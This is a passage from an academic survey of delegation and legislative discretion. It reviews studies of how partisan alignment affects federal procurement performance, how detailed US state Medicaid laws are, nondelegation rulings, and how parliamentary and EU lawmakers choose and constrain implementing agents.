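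Ian Turner's 2019 work on politicized policymaking adds an overseer, such as a court that can reject an agency's rule. Suppose the court sympathizes with industry. An agency head who favors strict regulation has a lot to lose if the court rejects the rule, and may therefore invest more in its quality. The legislature benefits from the better rule even though it doesn't fully share the views of either the agency head or the court. In Turner's model this works only if the court's review strengthens the agency's incentive to invest, so the model doesn't support appointing biased officials whom nobody checks.

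### Federal contracts under friendly and unfriendly presidents

Officials who disagree with a principal might work harder for the reasons given in these models, but disagreement could also discourage them. Some of the best evidence concerns procurement officers, the American civil servants who buy services and construction work for the federal government and check that contractors deliver. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) links federal personnel records to voter registration data to compare officials' party with the president's.

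Researchers matched about two-thirds of the 2.9 million employees in the records. Political appointees hold about 0.24 percent of federal positions. The share of Democrats among them was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, but the share hardly changed among civil servants. Every new president therefore inherits many officials who belong to the other party.

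When a Republican president succeeds a Democrat, Republican procurement officers become aligned with the White House and Democratic officers become misaligned. Spenkuch and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of alignment from the effect of ability by comparing each officer's contracts in aligned years with the same officer's contracts in misaligned years. Their data covered 1,079,923 contracts and 15,187 officers between 2004 and 2019.

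The average contract cost 18.6 percent more than its initial value. When the officer belonged to the president's party, the overrun was smaller by about 1.1 percent of the initial value, or 6 percent of the average overrun. The difference was 1.8 percent of the initial value for contracts of at least $25,000 and indistinguishable from zero for smaller ones. A typical $100,000 contract would overrun by about $28,200, and having an officer from the president's party would save about $1,800 of that. The effect was about the same size around the changes from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump. On contracts due to last at least 148 days, a shared party also reduced delays by about 4 percent of the average delay.

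Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that aligned officers handled fewer contracts or ones that were more likely to go well, or that good performance did more for their careers. Morale more plausibly explains why they performed better. In a government survey with about 5.6 million responses, employees who were more likely to be Democrats said they found their work more important and were more willing to make an extra effort when a Democrat was president. But the evidence on morale is weaker than the evidence on costs, because the survey is anonymous and the researchers had to estimate each person's politics from sex, minority status and department.

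The overruns are also unlikely to be drift in the usual sense. There is no distinctively Republican way to buy cleaning services, and neither party gains when a contract goes over budget. Instead, officials who dislike the government's aims seem to put less effort into routine work for it, a harm from bias that the standard model leaves out. This is compatible with Che and Kartik's argument, because their adviser works harder in the hope of changing a decision, and a procurement officer cannot change a president's policies by managing a contract well. It also fits theories such as Prendergast's, in which officials care about what the government produces. If they cared only about having a government job, a change of president should make little difference to their work.

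The study has important limitations. It excludes the Defense Department, which accounts for about 35 percent of service and works contracts, and it uses party affiliation as a proxy for ideology. In fifteen states the affiliation is itself a commercial data company's estimate, though the results hold without the officers matched to those states. The study also measures alignment with the president, who may disagree with the legislature that wrote the law.

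### Political appointees and career managers

In a 2007 article, the political scientist David Lewis found that federal programs under politically appointed bureau chiefs received lower management grades than programs under career managers. If alignment makes officials work harder, the appointees might have been expected to do better. The grades came from the George W. Bush administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool. Career managers had more experience in their bureaus and stayed in their jobs longer, and both were associated with higher grades. The appointees were better educated and had more varied careers, but these advantages were not associated with higher grades.

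Lewis's study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the procurement evidence, because he compared different managers running different programs, and presidents may send appointees to programs that are already in trouble. But any political favoritism in an administration's own ratings would probably have raised its appointees' scores, so it is unlikely to explain why they were lower.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Spenkuch and colleagues observed the same officer under different presidents, so the officer's skill stayed much the same while alignment changed. A president who replaces a career manager with a supporter changes both. The supporter may be more motivated but know less about the bureau, and may leave before learning much. If Lewis's comparison reflects cause and effect, the loss of experience outweighed any benefit from alignment.

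Anesi and Seidmann's warning still applies to Lewis's findings, since a president might prefer a less expert appointee for reasons unrelated to a shortage of loyal experts. However, the amateurs in Anesi and Seidmann's model give the principal better results than an expert would, and low management grades from the president's own administration hardly suggest that Lewis's appointees did the same. But the grades don't measure how closely policy followed the president's wishes, so an appointee could manage a program badly and still be the president's best choice.

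The procurement figures suggest that in routine jobs, even a small loss of skill can outweigh the benefit of loyalty. Suppose a new president replaced every procurement officer who voted for the other party with an equally capable supporter. The average overrun on contracts of $25,000 or more would fall by about 1.8 percent of the initial value. If the supporters' inexperience raised overruns by more than that, the government would do better to keep the original officers.

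## Detailed and vague laws in the United States

A legislature often has little say over who works in an agency, but it decides how precisely to write the law that the agency will carry out. In the standard model, the legislature sets tighter limits when the agency's aims are further from its own. In practice, legislators who want tight limits may lack the time, knowledge or votes to write them. The American states are a good place to study this because their legislatures work on similar problems with very different resources.

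### What it takes to write a detailed law

John Huber and Charles Shipan developed the leading theory of statutory detail in their book *Deliberate Discretion?*. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, assume that politicians care about policy, either for its own sake or because it helps them win elections. In their theory, politicians write detailed laws when they are able to and expect the detail to bring policy closer to what they want. Four conditions affect whether they do so.

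Legislators have a reason to write detailed laws when they are in conflict with the executive, usually because the governor belongs to the other party. Legislative capacity, which includes experience, staff and time, determines whether they can write such laws.

Bargaining costs are the obstacles to getting a law passed. The governor normally has to sign it, and would rather let a friendly agency make its own decisions. But if a program's costs are rising and the old law is no longer working, the governor may accept some unwelcome detail to get a new one. An opposition party that controls both chambers can choose the version it likes best among those the governor will sign. If it controls only one, it also has to bargain with the other chamber, where the governor's allies will try to remove the detail.

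Finally, legislators have less need of detailed law if they have other means of control, such as a veto over agency rules.

The theory's main claim is that these conditions work in combination. A legislature has no reason to limit an agency it trusts, even if it is well staffed, and it can do little to limit one it distrusts if it lacks staff. Higher pay for legislators should therefore produce more detailed laws mainly when the legislature is in conflict with the governor.

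### Medicaid laws in 1995 and 1996

Huber and colleagues tested this theory in the study of state Medicaid laws that supplied the Alaska and Massachusetts examples. They needed a subject on which every state had reason to act, because otherwise a short law might just mean that a state had nothing to fix. Medicaid was suitable because total payments had risen from $47.7 billion in 1987 to $152.9 billion in 1996, and the federal government had made it easier for states to depart from its rules.

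They searched a legal database for every non-budget law passed in 1995 and 1996 that affected medical care for Medicaid patients, then counted the new words. They left out Nebraska, whose legislature has only one chamber, and Virginia, which passed several near-identical copies of its bills. The other 48 states added more than 1.1 million words, an average of 24,681 each. South Dakota added 216 and California 277,496. States with a reputation for leading on health policy did not consistently write more. Minnesota added 91,659 words, but Florida added 9,282 and Hawaii 3,395.

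The main regressions cover 38 states outside the South. Southern Democrats were often conservative enough to agree with a Republican governor, so divided government there did not reliably indicate conflict. The researchers measured capacity by legislators' annual pay, because better-paid members stay longer, learn more and depend less on other jobs.

In this model, the effect of having an opposition party in charge of both chambers depends on legislators' pay. The regression gives −24,854 words for opposition control and +2.25 words for the *interaction term*, which is opposition control multiplied by annual pay in dollars. The first number would be the effect in a state that paid its legislators nothing. At $20,000 a year, the effect is −24,854 + 2.25 × 20,000, or about 20,100 more words than in a state where the governor's party holds both chambers. The effect is zero at $11,046, and 29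 of the 48 states paid more than that.

Where an opposition legislature can also veto agency rules, a second interaction term subtracts 25,520 words. Where the opposition holds only one chamber, the estimates are −20,020 words plus 0.51 words for each dollar of pay. The table uses these figures to compare each situation with a state where the governor's party controls the whole legislature.

| Legislators' pay | Opposition holds both chambers, no veto over rules | Opposition holds both chambers, with a veto | Opposition holds one chamber |
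|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −2,400 words | −27,900 | −14,900 |
| $20,000 | +20,100 | −5,400 | −9,800 |
| $30,000 | +42,600 | +17,100 | −4,700 |
| $40,000 | +65,100 | +39,600 | +400 |

The pattern matches the theory. When the opposition controls the legislature, laws become more detailed as legislators' pay rises. The increase is much smaller when the chambers are split. Legislatures seem to use a veto as a substitute for detail. On these figures, a legislature with a veto would need to pay its members about $22,400 before opposition control led to longer laws.

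The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. The veto estimate has a standard error of 11,247, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,000 to 48,000 words. The estimate fell to 13,804 when Huber and colleagues added the southern states, and they found no support for the theory when they analyzed the South separately.

The pay threshold also depends on how the regression is specified. Under the theory, poorly paid legislators have no reason to write less under divided government than under unified government, but the regression implies that they do because it fits a straight line. When the researchers replaced pay with an index of pay, staff and committees, an opposition legislature wrote more in every state. It is therefore safer to conclude that capacity strengthens the effect of conflict than that something changes at $11,046.

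State size might also explain the result, because large states tend to pay their legislators more and may need more law anyway. The main regression controls for Medicaid spending per person but not for population. But if size were the whole explanation, states with higher pay should also have longer laws when the governor's party controls the legislature. Huber and colleagues report that pay had no significant effect of its own when they added it to the regression. They also found no significant effect of close elections, recent changes of party control or the salary of the agency's head.

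The last result is some evidence against theories in which legislators give more discretion to more expert agencies. If legislators delegate because agencies know more, we might expect them to write shorter laws for more professional agencies. But an official's salary is a rough measure of an agency's expertise, and 38 states are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Huber and Shipan (2002) develop the same test in their book, *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*. They again use two years of state Medicaid laws and consider more rival explanations, including the parties' views on how active government should be. Their case study of Michigan also supports the importance of divided government.

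### Federal laws and automated counts

In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran had already studied how divided government affects Congress, using a different measure. They had each provision of selected major federal laws coded by hand for whether it delegated authority over policy to the executive, and they recorded which kinds of procedural constraint each law contained.

Their measure of discretion is D/M − (C/K) × (D/M), where D is the number of provisions that delegate, M is the total number of provisions, C is the number of kinds of constraint in the law, and K is the number of kinds it could have contained. Suppose a law has 200 provisions, of which 50 delegate, and uses four of ten possible kinds of constraint. Its delegation share is 0.25, and the constraints reduce that by four-tenths, to 0.15. With all ten kinds of constraint, it would score zero.

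Because the measure uses shares, a long law doesn't automatically score lower than a short one. A law with 20 provisions, five of them delegating, would also score 0.15 under the same constraints. Measured by word count, this shorter law would appear to leave far more discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government, so the two approaches give similar results on the effect of conflict despite measuring different things. But every member of Congress works in the same well-staffed institution, so these data provide little evidence about what happens when legislators lack capacity.

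Hand coding is slow, and coders have to make many subjective judgments. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, wrote software to do similar coding for a century of state laws. It works out the grammar of each sentence, including the subject, the main verb and any "not," then applies fixed rules. "The governor shall act" counts as a delegation, "the governor shall not" as a constraint and "the governor may act" as a permission. A fourth category, entitlements, covers sentences such as "the governor retains the power to."

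They checked the software against more than 150 pieces of European Community legislation that another researcher had coded by hand. The software found about twice as many delegations as the human coders, but the two counts were reasonably well correlated, with an R² of 0.44. For constraints, the R² was only 0.06, so the two counts were almost unrelated. In a separate blind check on delegations, the software and human coders agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

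Vannoni and colleagues then adapted Epstein and O'Halloran's formula to state governors and found more delegation when one party controlled the governorship and both chambers. Constraints hardly affect this version of the measure because it divides the number of sentences constraining the governor by all the sentences in a session's laws, which gives a tiny fraction. If a session's laws had 10,000 sentences, with 100 delegating to the governor and 20 constraining the governor, the constraints would lower the score by only 0.2 percent. The result therefore reflects how often legislators gave governors something to do, and the weak validation for constraints hardly affects it.

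Researchers also used this software to study civil service reform. During the twentieth century, the states introduced merit systems, which protect officials from political dismissal and so weaken politicians' control over them after delegation. If legislators use detailed laws to make up for that lost control, they should put more detail into laws after such a reform. If they mainly care about expertise, they might put in less, because a professional civil service needs less guidance.

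Between 1900 and 2000, states that introduced a merit system went on to pass about 15 percent more legal provisions in each two-year period than expected from their own trends and from other states, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 30 percent. Laws did not start becoming more detailed before the reforms, which makes it less likely that a general growth in government caused both changes. Vannoni and colleagues conclude that legislators were compensating for lost control.

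However, divided government had no detectable effect on the number of provisions in these regressions. This may be because the analysis didn't let the effect vary with legislative capacity, so states that lacked the capacity to respond could have masked an increase in well-resourced states. The total number of provisions in a state's laws may also be a poor measure of discretion.

### Do more words mean less discretion?

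Huber and colleagues read dozens of Medicaid bills before deciding to measure detail by word count. They found that long bills tended to specify who was eligible, how to enroll them and which procedures to follow. This makes word count a convincing measure for two laws that do the same job, as in Alaska and Massachusetts.

A statewide total is harder to interpret. A legislature may write 90,000 words because it wrote detailed rules for one program, or because it set up nine programs and left each agency fairly free. Drafting habits also affect the total. California's is huge partly because the state passes laws for individual counties, such as to authorize a new managed-care organization in one of them. Since the count covers only new words, it measures the change in discretion, and a state that added 216 words may still have a detailed older law in force.

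Some words also limit an agency more than others. Vannoni and colleagues explain that Huber and Shipan's book separates language about policy from language about procedure. An agency told only to consult certain groups and report by a certain date can still choose almost any policy, but if the law tells it to cover a particular treatment, it cannot refuse. Huber and Shipan started with the length of laws and also looked at how much of the text was about policy.

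After the civil service reforms, state laws contained more constraints, but also more permissions, entitlements and delegations. Vannoni and colleagues treat the total number of these provisions as a measure of lost discretion, although giving an agency permission to do something usually increases its discretion. The rise in provisions therefore shows that legislators wrote more law, but it is weaker evidence that they left officials less discretion.

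Researchers disagree on how to count the word "shall." Vannoni and colleagues count "the governor shall enforce regulations" as delegating authority. They report that Vakilifathi, in a 2019 study of charter school laws, counted "shall" as a sign of less discretion and "may" as a sign of more. Both readings are reasonable, because "shall" gives an official a task and also takes away the choice of not doing it. Counting such sentences cannot show how much freedom the official has in carrying out the task.

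A long law can also be vague throughout. An instruction to set "reasonable" rates after "appropriate" consultation settles very little. Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, therefore measured wording as well as length. They counted vague legal terms such as "reasonable" and "feasible," and used a dictionary database to estimate how specific each word was ("animal" is less specific than "dog"). Such measures can distinguish a long, precise law from a long, vague one, but they don't account for context. "Reasonable" may be precise in a field where courts have spent decades defining it.

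Word counts are most useful for comparing laws on one subject over a short period, as the Medicaid study did. That study's conclusions are more believable because Epstein and O'Halloran reached a similar result about conflict with a measure that doesn't depend on length.

### Vague laws as compromises

Legislators may leave a law vague because they can't agree on what it should say, rather than to benefit from an agency's knowledge. For example, if half of them want clinics in every school and half want none, they may still be able to pass a law requiring "adequate access" for children, with each side hoping the agency will interpret it favorably.

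VanSickle-Ward (2014), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, analyzed more than 250 health and welfare bills passed in 44 states during the 1990s and 2000s, and interviewed people involved in making policy. On prominent subjects, laws were more ambiguous when the parties disagreed, when many different interest groups were involved, and when power within the executive was divided among several officials. One such subject was mental health parity, the requirement that insurers cover mental illness on similar terms to physical illness. On less prominent subjects, such as subsidized savings accounts for people on low incomes, the link between conflict and ambiguity was weaker, and more conflict sometimes led to more detailed laws.

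Her results partly contradict the Medicaid study, because she found that political fragmentation causes more ambiguity than limited expertise or legislative capacity does. But they fit its estimates for split legislatures. Huber and colleagues expected a split legislature to write less detail than a united opposition, and at most levels of pay their estimates show that split legislatures write even less than legislatures controlled by the governor's party. The two accounts differ most over conflict between the parties. In Huber and Shipan's theory, conflict leads to detail if the opposition has the votes to impose it. In VanSickle-Ward's account, opponents of a prominent bill usually have enough influence to force a compromise, and legislators drop the details first to reach one.

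Her finding makes it harder to infer legislators' motives from the laws they pass. A vague law may reflect trust in an agency's expertise, but it may also give wide discretion to an agency that half the legislature distrusts. The ally principle would fail in that case, even if every legislator believed in it. A legislature that delegates to avoid a quarrel also has no particular reason to check whether the agency is competent to settle it.

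### Forcing legislators to decide

Some American judges and scholars think legislators delegate too much because delegating lets them avoid blame for unpopular choices. Their remedy is the *nondelegation doctrine*, a constitutional rule that a legislature may not hand over too much of its lawmaking power. Federal courts have rarely used it to strike down a law, but some Supreme Court justices want to revive it, partly because they hope Congress would then write the details itself.

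Events in 2021 suggested that this might not work. In June, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would need clear new authority from Congress to extend a pandemic ban on evictions beyond July. Supporters in Congress failed to pass a law, and congressional leaders asked the White House to extend the ban under existing law. The White House did so, and the Court struck down the new ban. In Huber and Shipan's framework, the Court had given legislators a stronger reason to be specific but had not made it easier for them to agree.

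State courts have used the doctrine much more often, so Walters and Ash could test the idea more systematically. They identified 1,668 cases in which a state supreme court considered whether a law delegated too much to the executive or to an independent agency. The courts upheld the law in about 81 percent of these cases. The researchers then examined whether the decisions changed how state legislatures wrote later laws.

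Nondelegation cases explain an estimated 1.5 percent of the variation in how much state legislatures delegate, so knowing how a state's courts had ruled would help very little in predicting how much its legislature delegated. A state's population and general political leaning were among the better predictors. Legislatures with more staff expertise in policy analysis delegated a smaller share of decisions, which supports Huber and Shipan's emphasis on legislative capacity.

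The true figure may be lower than 1.5 percent. Walters and Ash ran 156 regressions covering different measures and periods, and 14.7 percent of them (about 23) gave a statistically significant result. At the lenient threshold they used, about 16 would be significant by chance if the decisions had no effect. Some of the significant results also contradicted the theory. For example, legislatures delegated less, not more, after courts had upheld a larger share of laws.

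In 150 cases, a court struck down a law after at least ten years without doing so. In the period since 1950, legislatures in the affected states then used more vague and open-ended wording than legislatures elsewhere. Over all years, there was weak evidence that vague wording fell in the long run in laws that delegated to agencies. The increase may have occurred because legislators who couldn't agree on details, and could no longer openly assign the decision to an agency, used words like "appropriate" to the same effect, but the measures of wording cannot confirm that motive.

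### Does detail improve results?

None of these studies examines whether detailed laws work better. *More Laws, More Growth?* (Ash, Morelli and Vannoni, 2022) comes closest. It studies legislation and economic growth in the states from 1965 to 2012, using the same kind of software to count legal provisions.

A simple comparison of legislation and growth would be misleading, because a growing economy may create a need for more law. The researchers used changes in the other 49 states to predict how much each state would legislate. When many states pass laws on banking, for example, a state with little banking law tends to add more than a state that has plenty, perhaps because it can copy the other states' laws. If the national trend affects a state's growth only by changing its laws, any growth that follows the predicted increase must come from the legislation. This is a strong assumption,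 because a new technology might lead many states to legislate and also raise growth directly.

Ash and colleagues estimate that 10 percent more provisions raised growth in output per person by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, when average growth was about 3 percent. The effect came from laws on economic regulation and public finance, and they found no effect for social regulation or for procedural matters such as running elections. The effect was larger in states that started with less law. When they used word count instead of provisions, the estimate was no longer statistically significant, which is another reason to be careful about treating length as a measure of substance.

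The effect came from *contingent clauses*, which apply only under stated conditions and contain words such as "if," "unless" or "provided that." About a fifth of provisions were contingent. Such clauses allow legislators to write a detailed law without fixing one policy for every situation. In the pollution example, they could require a cut of 30 percent, or 45 percent if monitors recorded more than a certain level of pollutant. The required cut would then depend on the facts, but the agency could not choose between the two figures. Legislators would need to know in advance which readings mattered, however, and the agency would probably still run the monitors.

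Ash and colleagues explain the link with growth differently. In their model, a law with many conditions is more expensive to carry out, so legislators who care about the public pass it only when they have good evidence that it will help. These laws do better on average because legislators select them more carefully. If this is right, adding conditions to a bad law would not improve it.

The study also cannot show that limiting discretion helps the economy, because it counts how much law a state passed, which could include new powers for agencies, limits on them, or deregulation. Ash and colleagues mention a 2005 Texas law that took power away from a telecommunications regulator and still contained many detailed provisions. They call the number of provisions "legislative output" in this study, while Vannoni's paper, by the same three researchers, uses a very similar count to measure how little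 discretion officials have.

Studies elsewhere have had contrary results. Ash and colleagues cite research linking more pages of federal regulation to slower national growth, and a study of Italy in which politicians passed too many poor laws to impress voters. Ash's team suggests that American states do better because they compete for businesses and can learn from one another's reforms.

Growth is an indirect measure of whether an agency has used its expertise well. A more useful measure for Medicaid would be whether patients in states with more detailed laws received better care, or the same care at lower cost. Huber and colleagues explain why some states wrote much longer laws than others, but their data do not cover patient outcomes.

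## Detailed and vague laws in parliamentary systems and the European Union

In a parliamentary system, the government depends on parliament's support, and its ministers usually draft the laws that their own ministries will carry out. In *Law and the Construction of Policy*, Edward Page compares laws that Germany, France, Britain, Sweden and the United States passed in 2014, and points out that European executives are largely delegating to themselves. A party that governs alone has little reason to limit its own ministers. If distrust leads to detailed laws in parliamentary systems, it normally has to be distrust between parties that share power.

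Suppose a Green party runs the environment ministry in coalition with a more business-friendly partner. The Green minister wants emission cuts five percentage points stricter than safety requires, while the partner wants only what safety requires. Once the law is in force, the minister's staff will write the pollution rules, and the partner will struggle to keep track of every decision. But the partner can insist on limits in the law itself while the minister still needs its votes. With the figures used earlier, it would want the law to cap the cuts at 45 percent.

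A minority government faces similar demands from opposition parties, whose votes it needs to pass each bill. These parties control no ministries, so they have even more reason to ask for detail.

Coalition partners can also check a minister in other ways, such as by amending bills in parliamentary committees. Martin and Vanberg (2020), in *Coalition government, legislative institutions, and public policy in parliamentary democracies*, argue that policy should reflect a compromise among all the governing parties where institutions let them enforce their bargains. A partner with strong powers of this kind may need less detail in the law, much as American legislators seemed to when they could veto agency rules.

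### Labor laws in nineteen countries

Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems*, tested their theory on 19 parliamentary democracies. They couldn't repeat the Medicaid study because no single issue required all 19 countries to legislate at the same time, so they used labor law instead. Robert Kagan, in *Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law*, reports that they examined 4,100 labor laws from 1986 to 1998.

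For example, he compares French and Irish laws that ban sex discrimination in employment but make exceptions for jobs such as modeling clothes. The French law, from 1983, exempts any job for which a person's sex is the deciding condition. It adds one sentence requiring the Conseil d'État, a senior state legal body, to list those jobs by decree after consulting employers and workers. The Irish law takes two pages to set out when sex can be a lawful qualification, and doesn't expressly let civil servants add to the list.

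Some laws may be longer only because they are in wordier languages, so Huber and Shipan corrected their page counts for language and printing style. Cooter and Ginsburg (2002) give an example of a language correction in *Leximetrics*, a draft paper on the length of European laws. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has 1,741 words in English, 1,272 in Finnish and 1,936 in French, so they multiplied the length of Finnish laws by 1.37 and of French laws by 0.90 to make them comparable with English ones.

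Large differences remained after Huber and Shipan's correction, as these figures from Kagan's account show.

| Country | Average length of a labor law |
|---|---|
| Norway, Sweden and Finland | 5 or 6 pages |
| France | 21 pages |
| Median of 14 European countries | 25 pages |
| Germany, Italy and Spain | 38 to 42 pages |
| Ireland | 54 pages |
| United Kingdom | 121 pages |

Other things being equal, coalitions generally wrote longer laws than single-party majorities, and minority coalitions tended to write even longer ones. Laws were also longer in countries with federal constitutions, such as Germany. Kagan suggests this is because national legislators there have to rely on regional governments they don't control.

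The countries at the two ends of the table don't fit this pattern. Britain had single-party governments throughout the period, yet its laws were by far the longest. Minority governments were common in Sweden and Norway, where laws were among the shortest. The effect of coalitions therefore appears only after the regression controls for other national differences, and 19 countries are few for that purpose. The sample of 4,100 laws is effectively smaller than it looks, because laws from the same country share a constitution, courts and drafting offices.

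Coalitions might also write long laws for reasons other than distrust of ministers. Hurka argues in *Complex laws are the price of inclusive democracy* that laws become more complex as political conflict grows and more groups take part in the decision. If so, some of the extra pages may be exemptions each party wanted for its own supporters. VanSickle-Ward found that conflict in the American states often had the opposite effect, because opponents settled on vague wording.

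Another possibility is that coalitions pass fewer but larger laws. Tsebelis (1999) argued in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* that governments produce fewer significant laws when they contain more parties and those parties are further apart ideologically, and tested this on labor legislation. If a coalition combines several reforms in one bill, its average law will be longer even if each reform leaves ministers as much freedom as before.

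### Courts and drafting habits

Huber and Shipan attribute the length of Britain's laws to the common law, a tradition in which much of the law comes from judges' past decisions. British judges have tended to treat statutes as exceptions to the common law and interpret them narrowly, so drafters spell out whatever they want the courts to enforce. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, which organize much of their law in general codes, judges rely more on a statute's purpose. Canada, Australia and Ireland, which inherited the common law, also had longer labor laws than the continental average, but much shorter ones than Britain.

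Cooter and Ginsburg held the subject constant in a better way, by comparing the laws that 15 countries used to carry out the same European Union directives. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve, and each state writes its own law to achieve it. One directive made producers liable for defective products. Another required large multinational companies to set up works councils, through which they inform and consult their employees. The table gives lengths in words, with those of the laws adjusted for language. The last column covers agreements that companies reached with their workers before the works council laws existed, so as to be exempt from them.

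| Country | Product liability law | Works council law | Average company agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,699 | 20,676 | 2,384 |
| Ireland | 1,700 | 8,260 | 2,134 |
| France | 1,374 | 4,562 | 1,994 |
| Sweden | 514 | 4,668 | 1,641 |
| Norway | 816 | 509 | 1,600 |

Britain again stands out, scoring 2.14 on Cooter and Ginsburg's index of legislative detail, where the average country scores about 0. The Netherlands, a civil-law country, comes second at 0.48, just ahead of Ireland at 0.34. Britain and Ireland are the only common-law countries in the sample, which is too few to tell whether the common law makes laws longer or Britain is just unusual.

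Cooter and Ginsburg argue that legislators write detailed laws when they cannot easily correct a court's interpretation afterwards. They treated the number of bills a country passed over a decade as a sign of how hard bills were to pass, and found that legislation was longer in countries that passed fewer. But the test covered only 14 countries, and the result reached only the 90 percent confidence level, or 71 percent for product liability laws alone.

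The company agreements suggest that national drafting habits also matter. A company that signs an agreement with its workers isn't trying to control a ministry, yet agreements were longer in countries with longer works council laws, with a correlation of 0.52. But agreements differed much less between countries than laws did. The British law was more than four times as long as the Swedish one, while the average agreement under British law was only about 45 percent longer than its Swedish counterpart. Habit may therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference in the length of laws.

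Page has a more basic objection to treating length as a sign of how far lawmakers trust officials. He notes that Britain carries out most EU law through regulations, which ministers write, rather than acts of Parliament. A ministry therefore probably wrote the 20,676 words on works councils itself. It may have wanted to bind courts and companies, but the length is hardly a sign that it distrusted its own staff.

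A short law doesn't necessarily delegate anything either. French administrative authorities can make some regulations without permission from parliament, so a French statute that leaves out details may give them no new power. Swedish courts read a statute together with the reports and debates that preceded it, which may settle questions the statute leaves open. Page concludes that lawmakers in some countries may leave out details by convention, without deciding to give anyone discretion.

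Kagan describes a comparison by Cooter and Ginsburg of pollution law in three countries. The countries with shorter statutes did not have longer regulations, which suggests that short laws do not mainly leave the details to ministries. Japan's water pollution statute was 40 percent longer than Britain's, and its regulations on the subject were 6.6 times as long. American pollution statutes were much longer than those of the other two countries, and American regulations were longer still.

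Some countries leave the details of labor law to unions and employers, which political scientists call corporatist bargaining. Cooter and Ginsburg note that agreements between the two sides can implement a directive in certain areas. Norway's works council law may be only 509 words long because of such bargaining. In such a country, a brief labor law could leave civil servants with little to decide.

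Frequent changes of cabinet could make laws more or less detailed. Ministers who expect to lose office soon may want to bind their successors, and Cooter and Ginsburg count short time horizons among the reasons for detailed law. But Huber and Shipan's emphasis on capacity suggests that turnover makes laws less detailed, because new ministers have had little time to learn the subject. Italy had more than ten governments between 1986 and 1998 and still wrote longer labor laws than most of its neighbors. Nearly all of those governments were coalitions, though, so the effect of turnover can't be separated from that of conflict between coalition partners.

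### Who carries out European Union law

When EU lawmakers delegate power to implement a law, they choose mainly between the member states' own administrations and the European Commission, the Union's executive body. National ministers vote on EU laws in the Council, often jointly with the elected European Parliament. The Council resembles a coalition whose members each run a ministry, because each minister carries out the agreed law at home, where the others cannot easily supervise.

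Franchino (2007), in *The Powers of the Union*, studied how lawmakers chose between the Commission and national administrations when delegating tasks over several decades. According to Häge's (2008) review, Franchino asked both which of the two a law delegated to and how much discretion it gave them.

Franchino adapted the measure that Epstein and O'Halloran had developed for Congress and calculated it separately for each agent. Suppose a directive has 40 provisions, of which 12 give powers to national administrations and 4 to the Commission. If it places three of twelve possible kinds of constraint on national administrations, their discretion is 12/40 × (1 − 3/12), or 0.225. If it places six of the twelve on the Commission, the Commission's discretion is 4/40 × (1 − 6/12), or 0.05.

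Most EU laws in Franchino's study relied heavily on national administrations and gave them ample discretion, while tightly limiting the Commission. But when ministers in the Council disagreed about policy, some had reason to limit national discretion and rely more on the Commission. Majority voting made this shift easier, but the Commission's limited expertise made relying on it less attractive.

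A simplified example shows how these influences combine. Suppose five governments are passing a law on factory inspections. Four want a strictness of 6 on some scale, and the fifth wants 2. Each government's loss is the average distance, across all five countries, between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants. If national administrations have full discretion, inspections have a strictness of 6 in four countries and 2 in the fifth, so each of the four governments has a loss of 0.8. If the Commission sets a strictness of 6.5 everywhere, their loss falls to 0.5.

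The fifth government's loss would rise from 3.2 to 4.5, so it would block the law if the vote had to be unanimous. Under majority voting, the other four can outvote it. If the Commission wanted a strictness of 8, the four would lose 2 by using the Commission and would prefer to leave inspections to national administrations. They would do the same if the Commission knew so little about local factories that its average miss exceeded 0.8. The example therefore follows the ally principle, because a majority gives power to the Commission only if the Commission's decisions will be closer to what the majority wants than those of the national administrations taken together.

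*Where does implementation lie?* (Migliorati 2020) examined laws adopted after the Maastricht Treaty created the European Union in 1993. The Commission again had more discretion relative to national administrations when ministers could decide by majority vote and when conflict in the Council was greater. This supports Franchino's account in a later period, when the Union had wider powers.

Migliorati also found that lawmakers were more likely to involve EU-level bodies in complex policies. This seems to conflict with Franchino's finding that limited expertise counted against the Commission, but the Union has since set up many specialized agencies, such as the European Medicines Agency, so EU-level expertise may have improved. Lawmakers can also involve an expert body in a complex policy while still limiting what it may decide.

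Public opinion may also affect the choice. *Constraining the European Commission to please the public* (Ershova, Yordanova and Khokhlova, 2023) treats limits on the Commission as a way for lawmakers to respond to voters. If so, lawmakers may set tight limits because EU power is unpopular rather than because they doubt the Commission's aims or expertise.

### Automated measures of EU law

Franchino's method requires people to read and code every provision, which limits how many laws a researcher can cover. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained software to do this coding using provisions that people had already labeled, so it could learn which wording usually went with delegation or constraint, and which agent was involved. They also compared several common algorithms using a score that penalizes both missed provisions and false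 alarms.

They report that the software accurately reproduced the original study's measures of discretion, and they applied it to EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017. Researchers can use it to study far more laws than people could code by hand, but software that learns from human coders will also copy their mistakes. Its success shows that the coding is consistent enough to automate, but not that officials with high scores are free to choose in practice.

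*Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts* (2026) uses grammatical rules instead, as Vannoni and colleagues did for American state laws. Pagano, Franchino and colleagues also use named entity recognition, which picks out the names of people and organizations and so helps identify the body that receives a power. Other researchers can inspect the grammatical rules to see why the software counted a sentence as a delegation, which is harder with a trained algorithm.

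Constraints will be harder for any such method to identify than grants of power. The results from Vannoni and colleagues' software hardly matched human coding of constraints, and a method with that weakness could identify who received a power but miss the limits on it.

### Which American findings carry over

The effect of conflict has the widest support. In Congress and in well-paid state legislatures, laws tend to set tighter limits when lawmakers disagree with those who will carry them out. Disagreement among lawmakers has a similar effect in parliamentary coalitions and the Council. The EU evidence is especially useful because Franchino's measure doesn't depend on the length of a law, so British drafting habits and wordy languages can't explain the result.

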